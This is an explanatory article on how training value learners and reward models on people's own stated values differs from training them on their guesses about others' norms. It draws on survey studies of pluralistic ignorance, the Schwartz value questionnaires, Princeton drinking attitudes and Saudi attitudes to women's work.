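# Self-Reported Values and Perceived Social Norms as Training Data for Value Learning

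## What a question about values can measure

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to get machines to infer what people value or approve of from data that people supply. A value learner is a system that does this and then uses the result to judge or choose actions. The data may be questionnaire answers, labels on short stories, choices between two chatbot replies, or records of what people did. Some researchers ask each person for their own view. Others ask what most people would think, and some word the question so loosely that a respondent could give either answer. The two answers often differ, so learners trained on one or the other can reach different conclusions about the same people.

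Some specialists use "value learning" more narrowly. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws on a scheme by Liscio and colleagues that divides the work into identifying which values matter in a society, estimating how each member ranks them, and combining the rankings into one for everybody. In that paper, "value learning" means only the further task of learning from human examples how well a decision accords with a value. The broad sense covers all of these tasks, each of which starts from something a person said or did.

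### How human answers enter a learner

In supervised learning, people label each example, say as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and the developer adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The computation is the same whether the labellers gave their own opinions or their guesses about what the public thinks, and the model learns to predict whichever they gave.

Developers of chatbots usually add a step based on comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the difference: supervised fine-tuning teaches a language model to predict example answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, while preference training works on whole replies and tells the model which of two is better. The comparisons first go into a reward model, which learns to give every reply a score. Its usual form is

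P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here P is the probability that a judge picks reply A over reply B, and r_A and r_B are their scores. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If reply A scores one point higher, the probability is 0.73, and if it scores two points higher, 0.88. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change it, and no particular score marks a reply as neither good nor bad.

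In practice the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all comparisons. This loss is small when the reply people chose has the higher score and larger when the rejected reply does. A second model then learns to write replies that score well.

The formula goes back to the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which assumes that each item has one underlying strength and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, but for values its assumption is a strong one. If 70 of 100 people pick A, the model fits a lead of about 0.85, whether each person was wavering or two camps firmly disagreed. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) deals with this by sorting people into clusters with similar value preferences. *Learning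 the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rewards learned from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular human values, a problem that clustering doesn't solve. A score alone also doesn't show what question the judge had in mind. Separately, ratings of chatbot replies may not express values at all.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats demonstrations, and even a trainer's reward or punishment, as choices from a set of options, with the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its reward. A record of what people did can therefore train much the same kind of model as a record of what they said they preferred, if we assume they chose their actions because they thought them best.

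### Three kinds of answer

Take an invented firm of 100 people, where the issue is whether an employee may leave at closing time while colleagues are still at their desks. A researcher could ask any of these:

- "Do you yourself think it is appropriate to leave at closing time?" The answer is a personal endorsement, what the respondent herself holds to be important or appropriate.
- "How many of the 100 people here think it is appropriate?" This asks for a perceived norm, what she believes others hold to be important or appropriate.
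- "How many of the 100 will leave at closing time tomorrow?" This asks for an empirical expectation, what she believes others will in fact do.

Lin (2026), in *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure*, draws the same distinctions under slightly different names and cites experiments that elicited the three separately and found them related but distinct. Lin also points out that an empirical expectation is still a belief. In Lin's mathematical model, where people act partly on the norm they perceive, the average of what they expect others to do generally differs from the average of what they actually do. A headcount at the office door records what people actually do, so it is a fourth kind of data.

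Landlords interviewed in Oregon in the early 1970s gave very different answers about themselves and about other landlords. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports that all of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Both questions concerned conduct rather than approval, and the entry doesn't mention anyone checking the leases. Some landlords may have told the interviewer what sounded decent. But they can't all have been right about both themselves and each other unless the landlords outside the sample were very different.

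### What "the actual norm" can mean

There are at least three defensible ways to say what the norm in the firm really is.

Prevailing endorsement is the true distribution of personal endorsements in the group. If a value learner is meant to act on what people value, this looks like the obvious target, since it counts each person's own judgement rather than their guesses about what others endorse.

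Shared expectation is the perceived norm that most members have in common and act on. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes the best case for taking it seriously. In *The Rules We Live By*, she says a social norm exists when a large enough part of a population meets two conditions. These people must know that a rule exists and applies to the situation, and they must prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to, possibly with sanctions for those who don't. Nobody has to think the rule is a good one, so a rule that most people dislike can still be a social norm. Bicchieri describes how each person may secretly feel like a deviant while nobody openly questions the practice.

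Common practice is what people do. Its advantage is that an observer can record it without asking questions. Bicchieri objects that behaviour alone doesn't show what the norm is. She cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and so place them under an obligation. An observer who only counted acts of reciprocity would have found few and concluded that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, even though that norm was why they worked at night. A behaviour can also be common without a social norm sustaining it. Almost everybody brushes their teeth in the morning, and would carry on if others stopped.

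Conduct and private opinion are different quantities, so a learner can be right about one and wrong about the other. Bicchieri imagines a culture in which many individuals condemn corruption and the law forbids bribes, but bribing is widespread and tolerated. A learner trained on conduct would conclude that bribery is acceptable there, and a learner trained on private opinions could conclude the opposite, though each would be right about the quantity it was trained on.

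Whether a developer should measure shared expectations or personal endorsement depends on the use. A newcomer who wonders whether she will get disapproving looks needs to know the shared expectation, while a committee rewriting the staff handbook should care more about endorsement. Some evidence suggests that perceived norms also explain conduct better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur, who found that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society expected of them, rather than on what they personally thought they should do. The entry describes the wider evidence linking people's normative beliefs to their actions as mixed, partly because many studies did not separate the two kinds of belief.

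### One hundred employees

In this invented example, 70 of the firm's 100 employees privately approve of leaving at closing time and 30 do not. When asked how many of the 100 approve, each approver guesses 46 and each of the others guesses 26, so the average guess is (70 × 46 + 30 × 26) / 100 = 40. On a typical day, 35 people leave at closing time where everyone else can see them, and we can assume all 35 are approvers.

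Let reply A be "leaving at closing time is fine" and reply B be "stay until the others go". If A receives a share s of the choices, inverting the reward-model formula gives the best-fitting score difference, r_A − r_B = ln(s / (1 − s)).

| Training data | Share for A | r_A − r_B | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers | 70% | +0.85 | Most people approve |
| Guesses, given as numbers | 40% on average | −0.41 | Most people disapprove |
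| Guesses, given as "which reply would most colleagues prefer?" | 0% | no finite value | Everybody prefers B |
| Behaviour | 35% | −0.62 | Most people choose to stay |

The sign flips between the first row and the rest. The either-or version of the guess distorts the result most. Because 46 and 26 are both below half, every employee, including the approvers, picks B as the reply most colleagues would prefer. The learner receives 100 votes for B and none against, so a belief that was off by 30 points on average becomes unanimous evidence for a majority that does not exist. Without some limit on the scores, the fitted difference also keeps falling for as long as training runs.

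The learner trained on guesses still describes the shared expectation correctly. Everybody in the firm does believe that most colleagues disapprove, and half the approvers stay at their desks, presumably because of it. But its conclusion is wrong as an account of what most people endorse. The learner trained on own answers gets approval right, but anyone who used it to forecast conduct would expect a mostly empty office at ten past five, when 65 people would in fact still be there. The learner trained on behaviour counts departures correctly, but a developer who reads departures as approval would miss the half of the approvers who stay.

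The firm shows pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. It also shows the false consensus effect, in which people who hold a view think it is more common than other people do, since the approvers guess 46 and the others guess 26. A group can easily show both, because pluralistic ignorance compares guesses with the truth, while false consensus compares the two camps' guesses with each other. Writers often present them as opposites because they define false consensus as overestimating how many people agree with you, rather than by this comparison. By their definition the approvers would show the reverse, since they put their own camp at 46 when it numbers 70. The self-other gap, the difference between the average answer people give for themselves and the average they give for others, is 70 − 40 = 30 points.

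The average guess depends on which annotators are hired. It is 46 if all of them are approvers and 26 if none are, so no mix of the two groups brings it above half.

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 Americans how many of their compatriots supported various climate policies, and compared the guesses with national polls that used the same policy descriptions. Actual support ranged from 66 to 80 percent, while average guesses ranged from 37 to 43 percent. For a carbon tax, actual support was 67 percent and the average guess was 36.6 percent. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, which is the false consensus effect, but both parties' average guesses were below 50 percent, and the error they shared was much larger than the difference between them. The guesses clustered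 around 50 and 25 percent, so some people were probably choosing round numbers, but that can't fully explain the error, since 75 is just as round and much closer to actual support.

People sometimes underestimate and sometimes overestimate how many others share a view, so a developer can't correct their guesses just by adding to them. In the 11-country survey behind *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, people in seven countries underestimated how many others see climate change as mainly human-caused, by 12.3 points in Brazil, while people in the other four overestimated it, by 17.3 points in China. The direction can also change within a single sample. *COVID-19, normative attitudes and pluralistic ignorance in employer-employee relationships* compares respondents' own agreement with five statements, on a scale from 1 to 4, with their estimate for the majority of employees.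 Respondents averaged 2.74 for themselves and 2.19 for the majority on disclosing one's holiday location, but 3.00 for themselves and 3.30 for the majority on subsidising short-time workers. Field studies of campus drinking and of women's work have also found misjudged norms.

### When the private answer is not what people say

The 70 approvers might not tell the truth when asked, although we have assumed so far that they do. In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference because of perceived social pressure. He distinguishes it from self-censorship, which is only keeping quiet. An approver who stays at her desk and says nothing about it is censoring herself, but she is falsifying her preference if she joins in the grumbling about colleagues who leave on time. Kuran uses "private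 opinion" for the distribution of privately held preferences and "public opinion" for the preferences people convey in public.

Brown, Lewandowsky and Huang (2022), in *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes*, modelled how social pressure affects the attitudes people express. Each simulated person dislikes straying from her private attitude and also dislikes looking extreme among her neighbours, so she expresses a compromise. For example, Alison's private politics sit at 0.3 on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and her neighbours express views clustered around 0.7, so she expresses 0.48. People in the model judge the norm from what their neighbours express, but those views are also compromises, and the neighbours may not resemble the wider population. Brown and colleagues use the model to explain both pluralistic ignorance and false consensus. They also assume that people may not know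 their own private attitudes, in which case even an honest answer to "what do you yourself think?" would only approximate them.

The "own answers" a value learner trains on are only as private as the setting in which people gave them. Suppose the manager of the invented firm asks the question face to face, and the 35 approvers who stay late all say they disapprove. The learner then records 35 approvals instead of 70, and its score difference becomes −0.62, the same difference it would have learned from observing when people leave work.

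Anonymous surveys and list experiments both reduce the pressure to give socially acceptable answers. In a list experiment, respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, and half of them get a list with the sensitive statement added. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of respondents who agree with that statement. A developer can use this to estimate agreement across a whole firm, but not to label individual employees.

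## Value questionnaires answered for oneself and for most other people

Psychologists usually study values with anonymous questionnaires, many of which come from the work of Shalom Schwartz. He defines values as broad life goals that differ in importance and guide what a person does. His theory has ten values. Benevolence is care for the people one knows, and universalism extends that concern to everybody and to nature. Achievement is personal success by society's standards, and power covers wealth and authority. Self-direction is independent thought and action, stimulation is excitement and novelty, and hedonism is pleasure. The other three, security, conformity and tradition, favour keeping things as they are.

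Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. People who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too, and the values on the far side lower. Researchers have found roughly this pattern in more than 70 countries. Benevolence and universalism, which together make up "self-transcendence", sit opposite achievement and power, which make up "self-enhancement". People's answers for themselves differ most clearly from their answers for others on these two groups of values.

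### Ratings, portraits and centred scores

The simplest method is to ask for importance ratings. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate each item as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). In portrait questionnaires, which are less abstract, people read a description of a person in a sentence or two, such as "It is important to him to be rich", and rate how much that person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). To ask about a perceived norm, researchers keep the portraits and replace "like me" with "like most others" or "like a typical British citizen".

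A respondent who rates values can call all of them important. Ranking prevents this by making her put them in order. In a best-worst questionnaire, she sees a few values at a time and picks the most and least important. A developer could feed these choices almost directly into the reward-model formula, since they are already comparisons. But the choices, like reward scores, are only relative, so they show which values she puts first but not whether she cares much about any of them.

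Ratings also depend on how people use the scale. Suppose Ann gives power a 5 and averages 5.5 over all items, while Ben gives power a 3 and averages 2.5. On the raw scores, power matters more to Ann. Researchers often centre the scores by subtracting each respondent's own average, which gives Ann −0.5 and Ben +0.5. Power is now below average among Ann's values and above average among Ben's. The usual argument for centring is that real decisions involve trade-offs between values, so what people do depends on their priorities. Critics reply that Ann may really care more about everything, and centring would remove that difference. Centring also makes each person's scores depend on one another, because one can rise only if others fall.

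### The same portraits, answered twice

In *On being better than average in values*, Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026) gave 57 portraits to 361 people in the USA, 286 in China and 346 in Malaysia, all members of a commercial online panel. Participants rated the portraits for themselves and for "most other people", which the instructions explained as the average person in general. The American averages were as follows.

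| Value | Self | Rank | Others | Rank | Self minus others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.06 | 1 | 4.54 | 5 | +0.52 |
| Self-direction | 4.96 | 2 | 4.64 | 3 | +0.32 |
| Security | 4.93 | 3 | 4.77 | 1 | +0.16 |
| Universalism | 4.66 | 4 | 4.14 | 7 | +0.52 |
| Hedonism | 4.55 | 5 | 4.71 | 2 | −0.16 |
| Tradition | 4.37 | 6 | 4.05 | 9 | +0.32 |
| Conformity | 4.34 | 7 | 4.04 | 10 | +0.30 |
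| Achievement | 4.23 | 8 | 4.59 | 4 | −0.36 |
| Stimulation | 4.08 | 9 | 4.31 | 6 | −0.23 |
| Power | 2.99 | 10 | 4.07 | 8 | −1.08 |

The Americans' average ratings across the ten values were nearly the same for themselves (4.42) and for others (4.39). But their ratings of others varied much less from value to value, with 0.73 points between the highest and lowest, compared with 2.07 points for themselves.

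A value learner trained on the self column would rank benevolence first and power a distant last. One trained on the others column would rank security and hedonism first, and benevolence would lead power by only 0.47 points. If one plan served universalism and another served achievement, the first learner would favour the universalism plan by 0.43 points, and the second would favour the achievement plan by 0.45.

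The self column is evidence of which values people commonly endorse, at least among those who join online panels. The others column averages perceived norms, but it is weak evidence of a shared expectation because respondents disagreed about what most people value. The standard deviations of their ratings of others (0.89 to 1.22 points) were about as large as those for their own values (0.77 to 1.27). Few respondents can have held exactly the flat set of beliefs in the table. The averages are flat partly because respondents disagreed, and partly because, as Elster and colleagues found, individuals distinguished less sharply between other people's priorities than between their own.

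People who rate themselves and others in one sitting might contrast the two on purpose, or copy their first answers. Elster and colleagues therefore repeated the study with 363 Americans from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and waited 10 weeks between the two questionnaires. The differences remained, so contrast within a single sitting can't explain them. Power averaged 2.75 for self and 3.97 for others, and universalism ranked third for self (4.41) and last for others (3.45).

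Respondents in every country rated others higher than themselves on power, but the rest of the American pattern did not appear in every country. In Malaysia, benevolence averaged 4.81 for self and 4.80 for others, and universalism 4.52 and 4.53. Elster and colleagues found that raw and centred scores mostly gave the same results, but here they differ. The Malaysians rated others higher overall (4.61 against 4.44 across the ten values), and subtracting these averages makes benevolence 0.18 points higher for self. A developer would therefore find a small gap in benevolence only after centring the scores.

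The last sample was 227 students in Israel, who answered a 44-item version of the Schwartz Value Survey for themselves and for "a typical student". Benevolence ranked second among the students' own values and eighth among those they attributed to the typical student. The researchers asked 114 of the students about their university and 113 about their own department. The average absolute difference per value between the ratings for self and for the typical student was about 1.10 points for the university and 0.93 for the department. Elster and colleagues take this to mean that people misjudge familiar groups less. That may be right, but students in one department may also have more similar values, in which case the difference should be smaller even if everyone judges perfectly.

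### How much of this is feeling better than average?

In the better-than-average effect, people see themselves as higher than the average person on desirable attributes and lower on undesirable ones. Elster and colleagues argue that this effect extends to values. As part of their evidence, they subtracted each person's rating of others from the person's self-rating for each value, then correlated this difference with the self-rating. The correlation averaged 0.48 in the first American sample and 0.68 in the one with the 10-week delay.

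The trouble is that a person's own rating goes into both sides of the comparison. Let s be the standard deviation of own ratings, o the standard deviation of ratings of others, and r the correlation between the two ratings. The reported correlation then has to equal

(s − r·o) / √(s² + o² − 2·r·s·o)

For the first American sample, s averages 0.96, o averages 1.02 and r averages 0.45, so the formula gives 0.48. For the delayed sample, the averages are 0.94, 0.81 and 0.29, and it gives 0.67. Both results match the reported correlations almost exactly. The formula doesn't include the average ratings, so the correlation would be the same if everybody had rated others a point higher. It rose after the delay because r and o both fell, so the rise doesn't show a stronger bias, which the paper suggests it might.

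Elster and colleagues recognise the overlap, so they also split respondents into thirds by how much they cared about each value. In the first three samples, the top third rated themselves above others in 27 of 30 comparisons, and the bottom third rated themselves below others in 23 of 30. But people in the top third for a value are, by their own account, above average on it, so they would rate others lower even if they judged others' values perfectly.

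The exceptions are better evidence, and the paper relies on one of them. Even the third who cared most about power rated others' concern for it about as high as their own in the USA and China, and higher in Malaysia. Those ratings of others can't be right if other people resemble the sample and answer honestly. Similarly, the third who cared least about universalism in the delayed American sample rated themselves 0.29 points above others on it, and the third who cared least about benevolence in Israel rated themselves 0.46 points above others.

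### Tests against what compatriots say

*The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased* (Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with a total of 1,763 people. Every study compared respondents' own values with the values they attributed to others, and two also checked these estimates against a separate survey of the people whose values were being estimated. The gap between respondents' own values and their estimates of others' values does not measure the accuracy of those estimates, and in these studies the two measures sometimes led to different conclusions.

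In the first study, 210 German students rated how important each of Schwartz's values was to themselves, their family and their country. Power averaged 2.94 for self, 2.93 for family and 4.94 for country, while benevolence averaged 5.39, 5.16 and 4.17. These differences don't show that the students were wrong about Germans, because students differ from the general public, and someone who says that power is important to a country may be thinking of its government.

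In Hanel and colleagues' second study, a representative sample of 1,184 residents of Greater Manchester rated 21 portraits for themselves and for "a typical person living in Greater Manchester". They rated themselves higher than the typical resident on universalism (4.51 against 3.59) and benevolence (4.66 against 4.03), and lower on power (2.82 against 3.58) and hedonism (3.64 against 4.27). Respondents aged 18 to 24 valued achievement and stimulation about as much as they thought others did, while every older group thought others valued both more than they themselves did.

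The third study covered 105 Brazilians and used a different theory, Valdiney Gouveia's, which sorts values into six groups. Hanel and colleagues compared the participants' estimates with the answers that more than 1,000 Brazilians in a representative sample had given for themselves.

| Group of values | Respondents' own | Estimate for Brazilians | Brazilians' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence (health, stability, survival) | 6.04 | 5.19 | 5.89 |
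| Suprapersonal (beauty, knowledge, maturity) | 5.75 | 3.97 | 5.56 |
| Interactive (affection, belonging, support) | 5.41 | 5.26 | 5.45 |
| Excitement (emotion, pleasure, sexuality) | 4.84 | 5.23 | 4.94 |
| Promotion (power, prestige, success) | 4.67 | 4.96 | 4.83 |
| Normative (obedience, religiosity, tradition) | 4.37 | 4.76 | 5.57 |

Respondents rated other Brazilians' suprapersonal values far below their own and far below what Brazilians reported about themselves, so the two comparisons agree. On normative values, the comparisons point in opposite directions. Respondents underestimated how traditional Brazilians are by 0.81 points, but they rated other Brazilians as somewhat more traditional than themselves, so the self-other gap alone would suggest an overestimate. They overestimated promotion values by only 0.13 points, which could easily be chance.

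The fourth study, of 268 Brazilian students who were living abroad or had recently returned, gave the clearest case of overestimation. The students rated promotion values at 5.48 for Spaniards, 5.29 for Britons and 6.40 for Americans, while national samples in those countries rated their own at 4.37, 4.12 and 4.20. The students also overestimated Britons' suprapersonal values, which people generally consider important. They rated these at 5.35, below their own average but above the 4.96 that Britons reported. Hanel and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how important the more important values are to others and overestimate the less important ones. The gaps between people's ratings of themselves and of others mostly fit this conclusion, but the accuracy tests fit it less well.

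### The Common Cause survey

Crompton led the best-known British survey of this kind for the Common Cause Foundation, which campaigns to strengthen what it calls compassionate values, with funding from the environmental charity WWF-UK. *Perceptions Matter* (Crompton, 2016) reports that the polling company Ipsos MORI gave a portrait questionnaire to a representative sample of 1,000 British adults, who answered for themselves and for a typical British person. Crompton calls self-transcendence values "compassionate" and self-enhancement values "selfish", a loaded name for a group that includes ambition.

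In their own answers, 74 percent of respondents put compassionate values above selfish ones. Judging by the sample's own answers, 77 percent underestimated how much a typical British person cares about compassionate values and overestimated how much that person cares about selfish ones. If errors were equally likely in either direction, only about half would have done so.

The questionnaire is a standard one and a peer-reviewed paper gives the averages, which helps because a campaign for compassionate values would welcome this result. *Strangers in a Strange Land* (Sanderson, Prentice and colleagues, 2019) describes what appears to be the same British survey, along with a repeat among 1,005 Americans. The researchers varied the order in which people rated themselves and others, and centred the scores so that zero is a person's average across all the portraits. The British respondents averaged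 +0.57 on self-transcendence and −0.73 on self-enhancement for themselves. For a typical compatriot they gave +0.03 and −0.15, which is close to having no priorities. The Americans gave themselves +0.59 and −0.78, but gave a typical American −0.17 and +0.20. A learner trained on their estimates of a typical American would therefore rank self-enhancement above self-transcendence, the reverse of how Americans rate themselves. Crompton is also a co-author of both Hanel and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues, so the papers are not fully independent.

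Crompton argues that telling people what others really value would encourage them to vote and take part in public life. People who thought better of their compatriots' values were slightly more likely to say they had voted (the correlation was 0.11 in Britain and 0.07 in the USA). Three members of Hanel's team tested the idea in an unpublished experiment with 1,694 people. They told one group that about 74 percent of their compatriots valued self-transcendence more than self-enhancement, and found no effect on civic engagement, voting intentions or life satisfaction. They now think they chose poor outcome measures, since learning this can't change what someone did last year. Still, these results provide little evidence that people act on the norms they perceive, as they would have to if those norms were shared expectations.

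### Why the gap doesn't show who is wrong

Hanel and colleagues write that because their Manchester sample was representative, any difference between own and perceived values shows that people misperceive the city. This doesn't follow. If everybody described themselves accurately and judged the typical resident accurately, the two averages should match, so a gap means that something is off. But it could be the self-descriptions:

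average own answer − average estimate = error in own answers − error in estimates

For universalism in Manchester, the left side is 4.51 − 3.59 = 0.92. If residents really average 4.51, their estimates of others are 0.92 too low. If they really average 3.59, they overstate their own universalism by 0.92. If the true average is 4.05, both are off by 0.46. The survey data fit all of these possibilities equally well. Surveying more people would measure the 0.92 more precisely but wouldn't show which possibility is true. Statisticians call this an identification problem because the data determine the difference between two unknowns but neither unknown on its own.

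The accuracy tests in Brazil and abroad share this problem because they compare estimates with other people's answers about themselves. If a whole population overstates its concern for others, its members will seem to underestimate one another's concern even when they judge it correctly. Elster and colleagues also used online panels, whose members may really differ from "most other people".

The two questions may also differ in meaning. A woman who loves risk can say that a portrait of a thrill-seeker is very much like her. If half her city loves risk and half hates it, she may not know how to answer for a typical resident, and she might choose a rating near the middle of the scale even if she knows the exact proportions.

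This makes it hard for a developer to choose between training on people's own answers and training on their estimates of other people's. If the estimates are wrong, people's own answers are the better guide to which values most people endorse. If people flatter themselves, a learner trained on their own answers will overestimate how kind the population is. The next step is to look for evidence that bears on only one of these two errors.

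### Testing the explanations

Self-flattery fits the main pattern, since people mostly rate themselves higher on admired values and lower on power. But people could flatter themselves either by exaggerating their own kindness or by underestimating everybody else's, so this explanation doesn't establish which rating is wrong. In the Israeli study, Elster and colleagues tested for this motive by giving students a self-esteem questionnaire either before or after the value questions. The order made no overall difference, but among students whose ratings of self and others differed most, those who answered the self-esteem questionnaire afterwards reported higher self-esteem. This suggests a self-flattery motive, but the measure ignored the direction of the differences, so it would also have counted a student who rated herself as less kind and more power-hungry than others as seeing herself as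 better than average.

Hanel and colleagues argue against self-flattery as an explanation for the gap between people's own values and the values they attribute to others. They use data from the Common Cause survey, which included questions that detect a tendency to present oneself too favourably. People with a stronger tendency to do this gave slightly more favourable estimates of their compatriots' values, but self-flattery should have made those estimates less favourable. The argument isn't conclusive, because people who want to make a good impression may also avoid speaking ill of others.

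A narrower explanation is socially desirable answering, in which people claim values that sound good and the error is therefore in their own answers. There is some direct evidence on this, and most of it is against the explanation. Elster and colleagues cite three earlier studies for the view that self-reports of values show little of this bias. Crompton checked for conscious attempts to look good and for unconscious self-deception, and found that neither was associated with the values people reported. However, these checks can only detect differences between people. If everybody overstated their benevolence by half a point, the overstatement would be the same for people with high and low scores on the bias scale, and the correlation would be zero. None of these surveys used a list experiment, which would have hidden individual answers. The evidence therefore makes large errors in people's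 own answers less likely, but doesn't rule out an exaggeration that everybody shares.

Hanel and colleagues prefer to explain the gap by the settings in which people encounter strangers. We mostly see strangers in shops, at work, in advertisements and in the news, where people tend to be buying, competing or behaving badly, while we see our families being kind at home. An honest observer who generalised from this sample would overestimate how much others care about power, achievement and hedonism. Americans rated these values, and stimulation, as more important to others than to themselves. The German students' answers about their families also fit this explanation, although people who flatter themselves may flatter their relatives too.

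None of these studies measured what respondents had seen of strangers, so the explanation remains untested. The closest evidence comes from Sanderson and colleagues, who also asked respondents what values institutions such as the media, business and government encourage. People who thought institutions encouraged self-enhancement also tended to think their compatriots valued it, with correlations of 0.29 in Britain and 0.42 in the USA. Exposure to such institutions could produce these correlations, but so could a generally gloomy view of society.

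A simple explanation is that people don't know what others value. Someone who is unsure will avoid extreme answers and rate every value near the average, which flattens the estimates without any bias for or against other people. Hanel and colleagues found in all four studies that the more important respondents considered a value, the further they placed themselves above others on it. Uncertainty alone would produce this result, because shrinking estimates towards the middle lowers them most for the most important values and raises them most for the least important.

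However, shrinking every difference by the same proportion can't change the order of the values. In the American panel, the range of the ratings for others is about 35 percent as wide as the range of the ratings for self. If uncertainty had only shrunk the differences by that much, universalism's lead over achievement would have fallen from 0.43 points for self to about 0.15 for others. Instead, respondents rated universalism 0.45 points below achievement for others. Shrinkage alone also can't explain why the Americans preferred self-transcendence themselves but attributed a preference for self-enhancement to the typical American. A developer who tried to correct the ratings for others by stretching them to the range of the self-ratings would make this error worse, because achievement's lead over universalism would grow from 0.45 to about 1.3 points.

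## Norms that a group misjudges: drinking at Princeton and women's work in Saudi Arabia

The value surveys left open whether people misjudge one another or flatter themselves. Two field studies come closer to an answer because each covers a single practice among people who live alongside one another. The first is about drinking at Princeton. The second is about wives' jobs in Saudi Arabia, where the researchers also checked whether men's own answers were sincere and then showed some of the men what the others had said.

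### Comfort with drinking at Princeton

The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported four studies of Princeton students in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993). In the first, 132 undergraduates rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they felt with students' drinking habits and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. Their ratings averaged 5.33 for themselves and 7.04 for the average student. The gap was wider among women (4.68 against 7.07) than among men (6.03 against 7.00).

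A learner trained on the second question would overestimate students' reported comfort with drinking by about 1.7 points. But it could fairly be said to describe a shared expectation, because students' estimates varied less than their own comfort (the standard deviations were 1.63 and 2.73), and men and women gave almost the same estimate. Estimates of an average should vary less than individual attitudes, but in the value surveys the estimates varied about as much as people's own answers.

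The second study, with 242 students, added a question about friends and varied whether students rated themselves or the average student first. In either order, students rated themselves less comfortable with drinking than the average student. They also rated themselves less comfortable than their friends, which fits poorly with the theory that people misjudge others because they mostly see strangers in shops and on the news.

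Prentice and Miller then followed students through a semester. The men's own attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed the norm to be, while the women's did not. People's personal views are therefore not always independent of their misperception of the norm. A developer who surveyed these men in December would have recorded sincere opinions that were partly shaped by their misperception in September.

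In the last study, the researchers asked 94 students about a new university ban on beer kegs. Students who thought their view differed from the average student's were less willing to collect signatures or spend time on a protest, and they expected to attend fewer reunions after graduating. The protest result may be unsurprising, since someone who minds the ban less has less reason to protest. The reunion result is harder to explain that way, but the data are correlational. A student who already felt out of place might both think her views unusual and plan to skip reunions.

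None of the four studies checked whether students' own answers were sincere. Some students may have expressed less approval of drinking to a psychologist than they would have to a roommate.

### Married men in Riyadh

In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly make the final decision on whether their wives take a job. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men came to a hotel in groups of 30 from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. They answered anonymously on their phones, with every other chair turned round so that neighbours couldn't see the screens.

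The main statement was "In my opinion, women should be allowed to work outside of the home," and 87 percent of the men agreed. Each man then guessed how many of the other 29 had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 percent, and 72 percent of the men guessed too low. Supporters guessed 18.7 of the 29 on average and opponents guessed 13.4, so the false consensus effect appeared here too.

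The median guess in Riyadh was 67 percent, so most of the men knew they were in a majority but were wrong about its size. *Surprising insights from a global study on perceptions of gender norms* (2023) repeats the popular claim, which these figures don't support, that most of the men thought a majority of their peers were opposed. Bursztyn and colleagues define pluralistic ignorance as believing that most others hold the contrary opinion, which is a bigger mistake than most of these men made. If a developer had asked each man which view most of the room held, most answers would have been right, whereas in the invented firm the same wording produced a unanimous error.

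The guesses also depended on which group the men were judging. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men and asked how many of 30 random residents of their neighbourhood would agree. Men who had not seen the true figure guessed 43.9 percent on average. There was no prize this time, and the word "residents" may have made the men think of older people. The table shows the result of applying the reward-model formula to the Riyadh data, treating each share as the share of choices in favour of women working outside the home.

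| Data | Share in favour | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Men's own opinions | 87% | +1.90 |
| Guesses about the other men in the room | 63% | +0.53 |
| Later guesses about neighbourhood residents | 44% | −0.25 |
| Wives who worked outside the home | 8% | −2.39 |

The last row is the least useful guide to approval, because it also reflects which jobs existed, who looked after the children and what the wives wanted. A learner trained only on conduct could not separate these factors from approval.

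### Checking the private answers with a list experiment

The 87 percent figure could be too high if some participants told researchers what sounded modern, or too low if some supporters hid their view in case a neighbour found out. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran an anonymous online survey of about 1,500 married men across the country. Of the men who answered the question directly, 82 percent agreed with the statement. On average, respondents guessed that about 57 percent of the others agreed, which was 25 points too low.

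All the men took part in a list experiment, in which they reported only how many statements they agreed with. The control group's list had three statements, about hiring preferences for Saudis, unemployment insurance and the minimum wage. The treatment group's list had the same three plus the statement about women's work. Only the control group then answered the direct question. Because the men were randomly assigned to the groups, both groups should agree with the same number of the three shared statements, on average.

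Suppose 100 men read the short list and report 190 agreements in total, an average of 1.90. Another 100 read the long list and report 270, an average of 2.70. The 80 additional agreements must come from the added statement, and each man can agree with it only once, so 80 of the 100 support women working outside the home. Nobody can tell which 80, because a man who reports 2 may or may not be among them.

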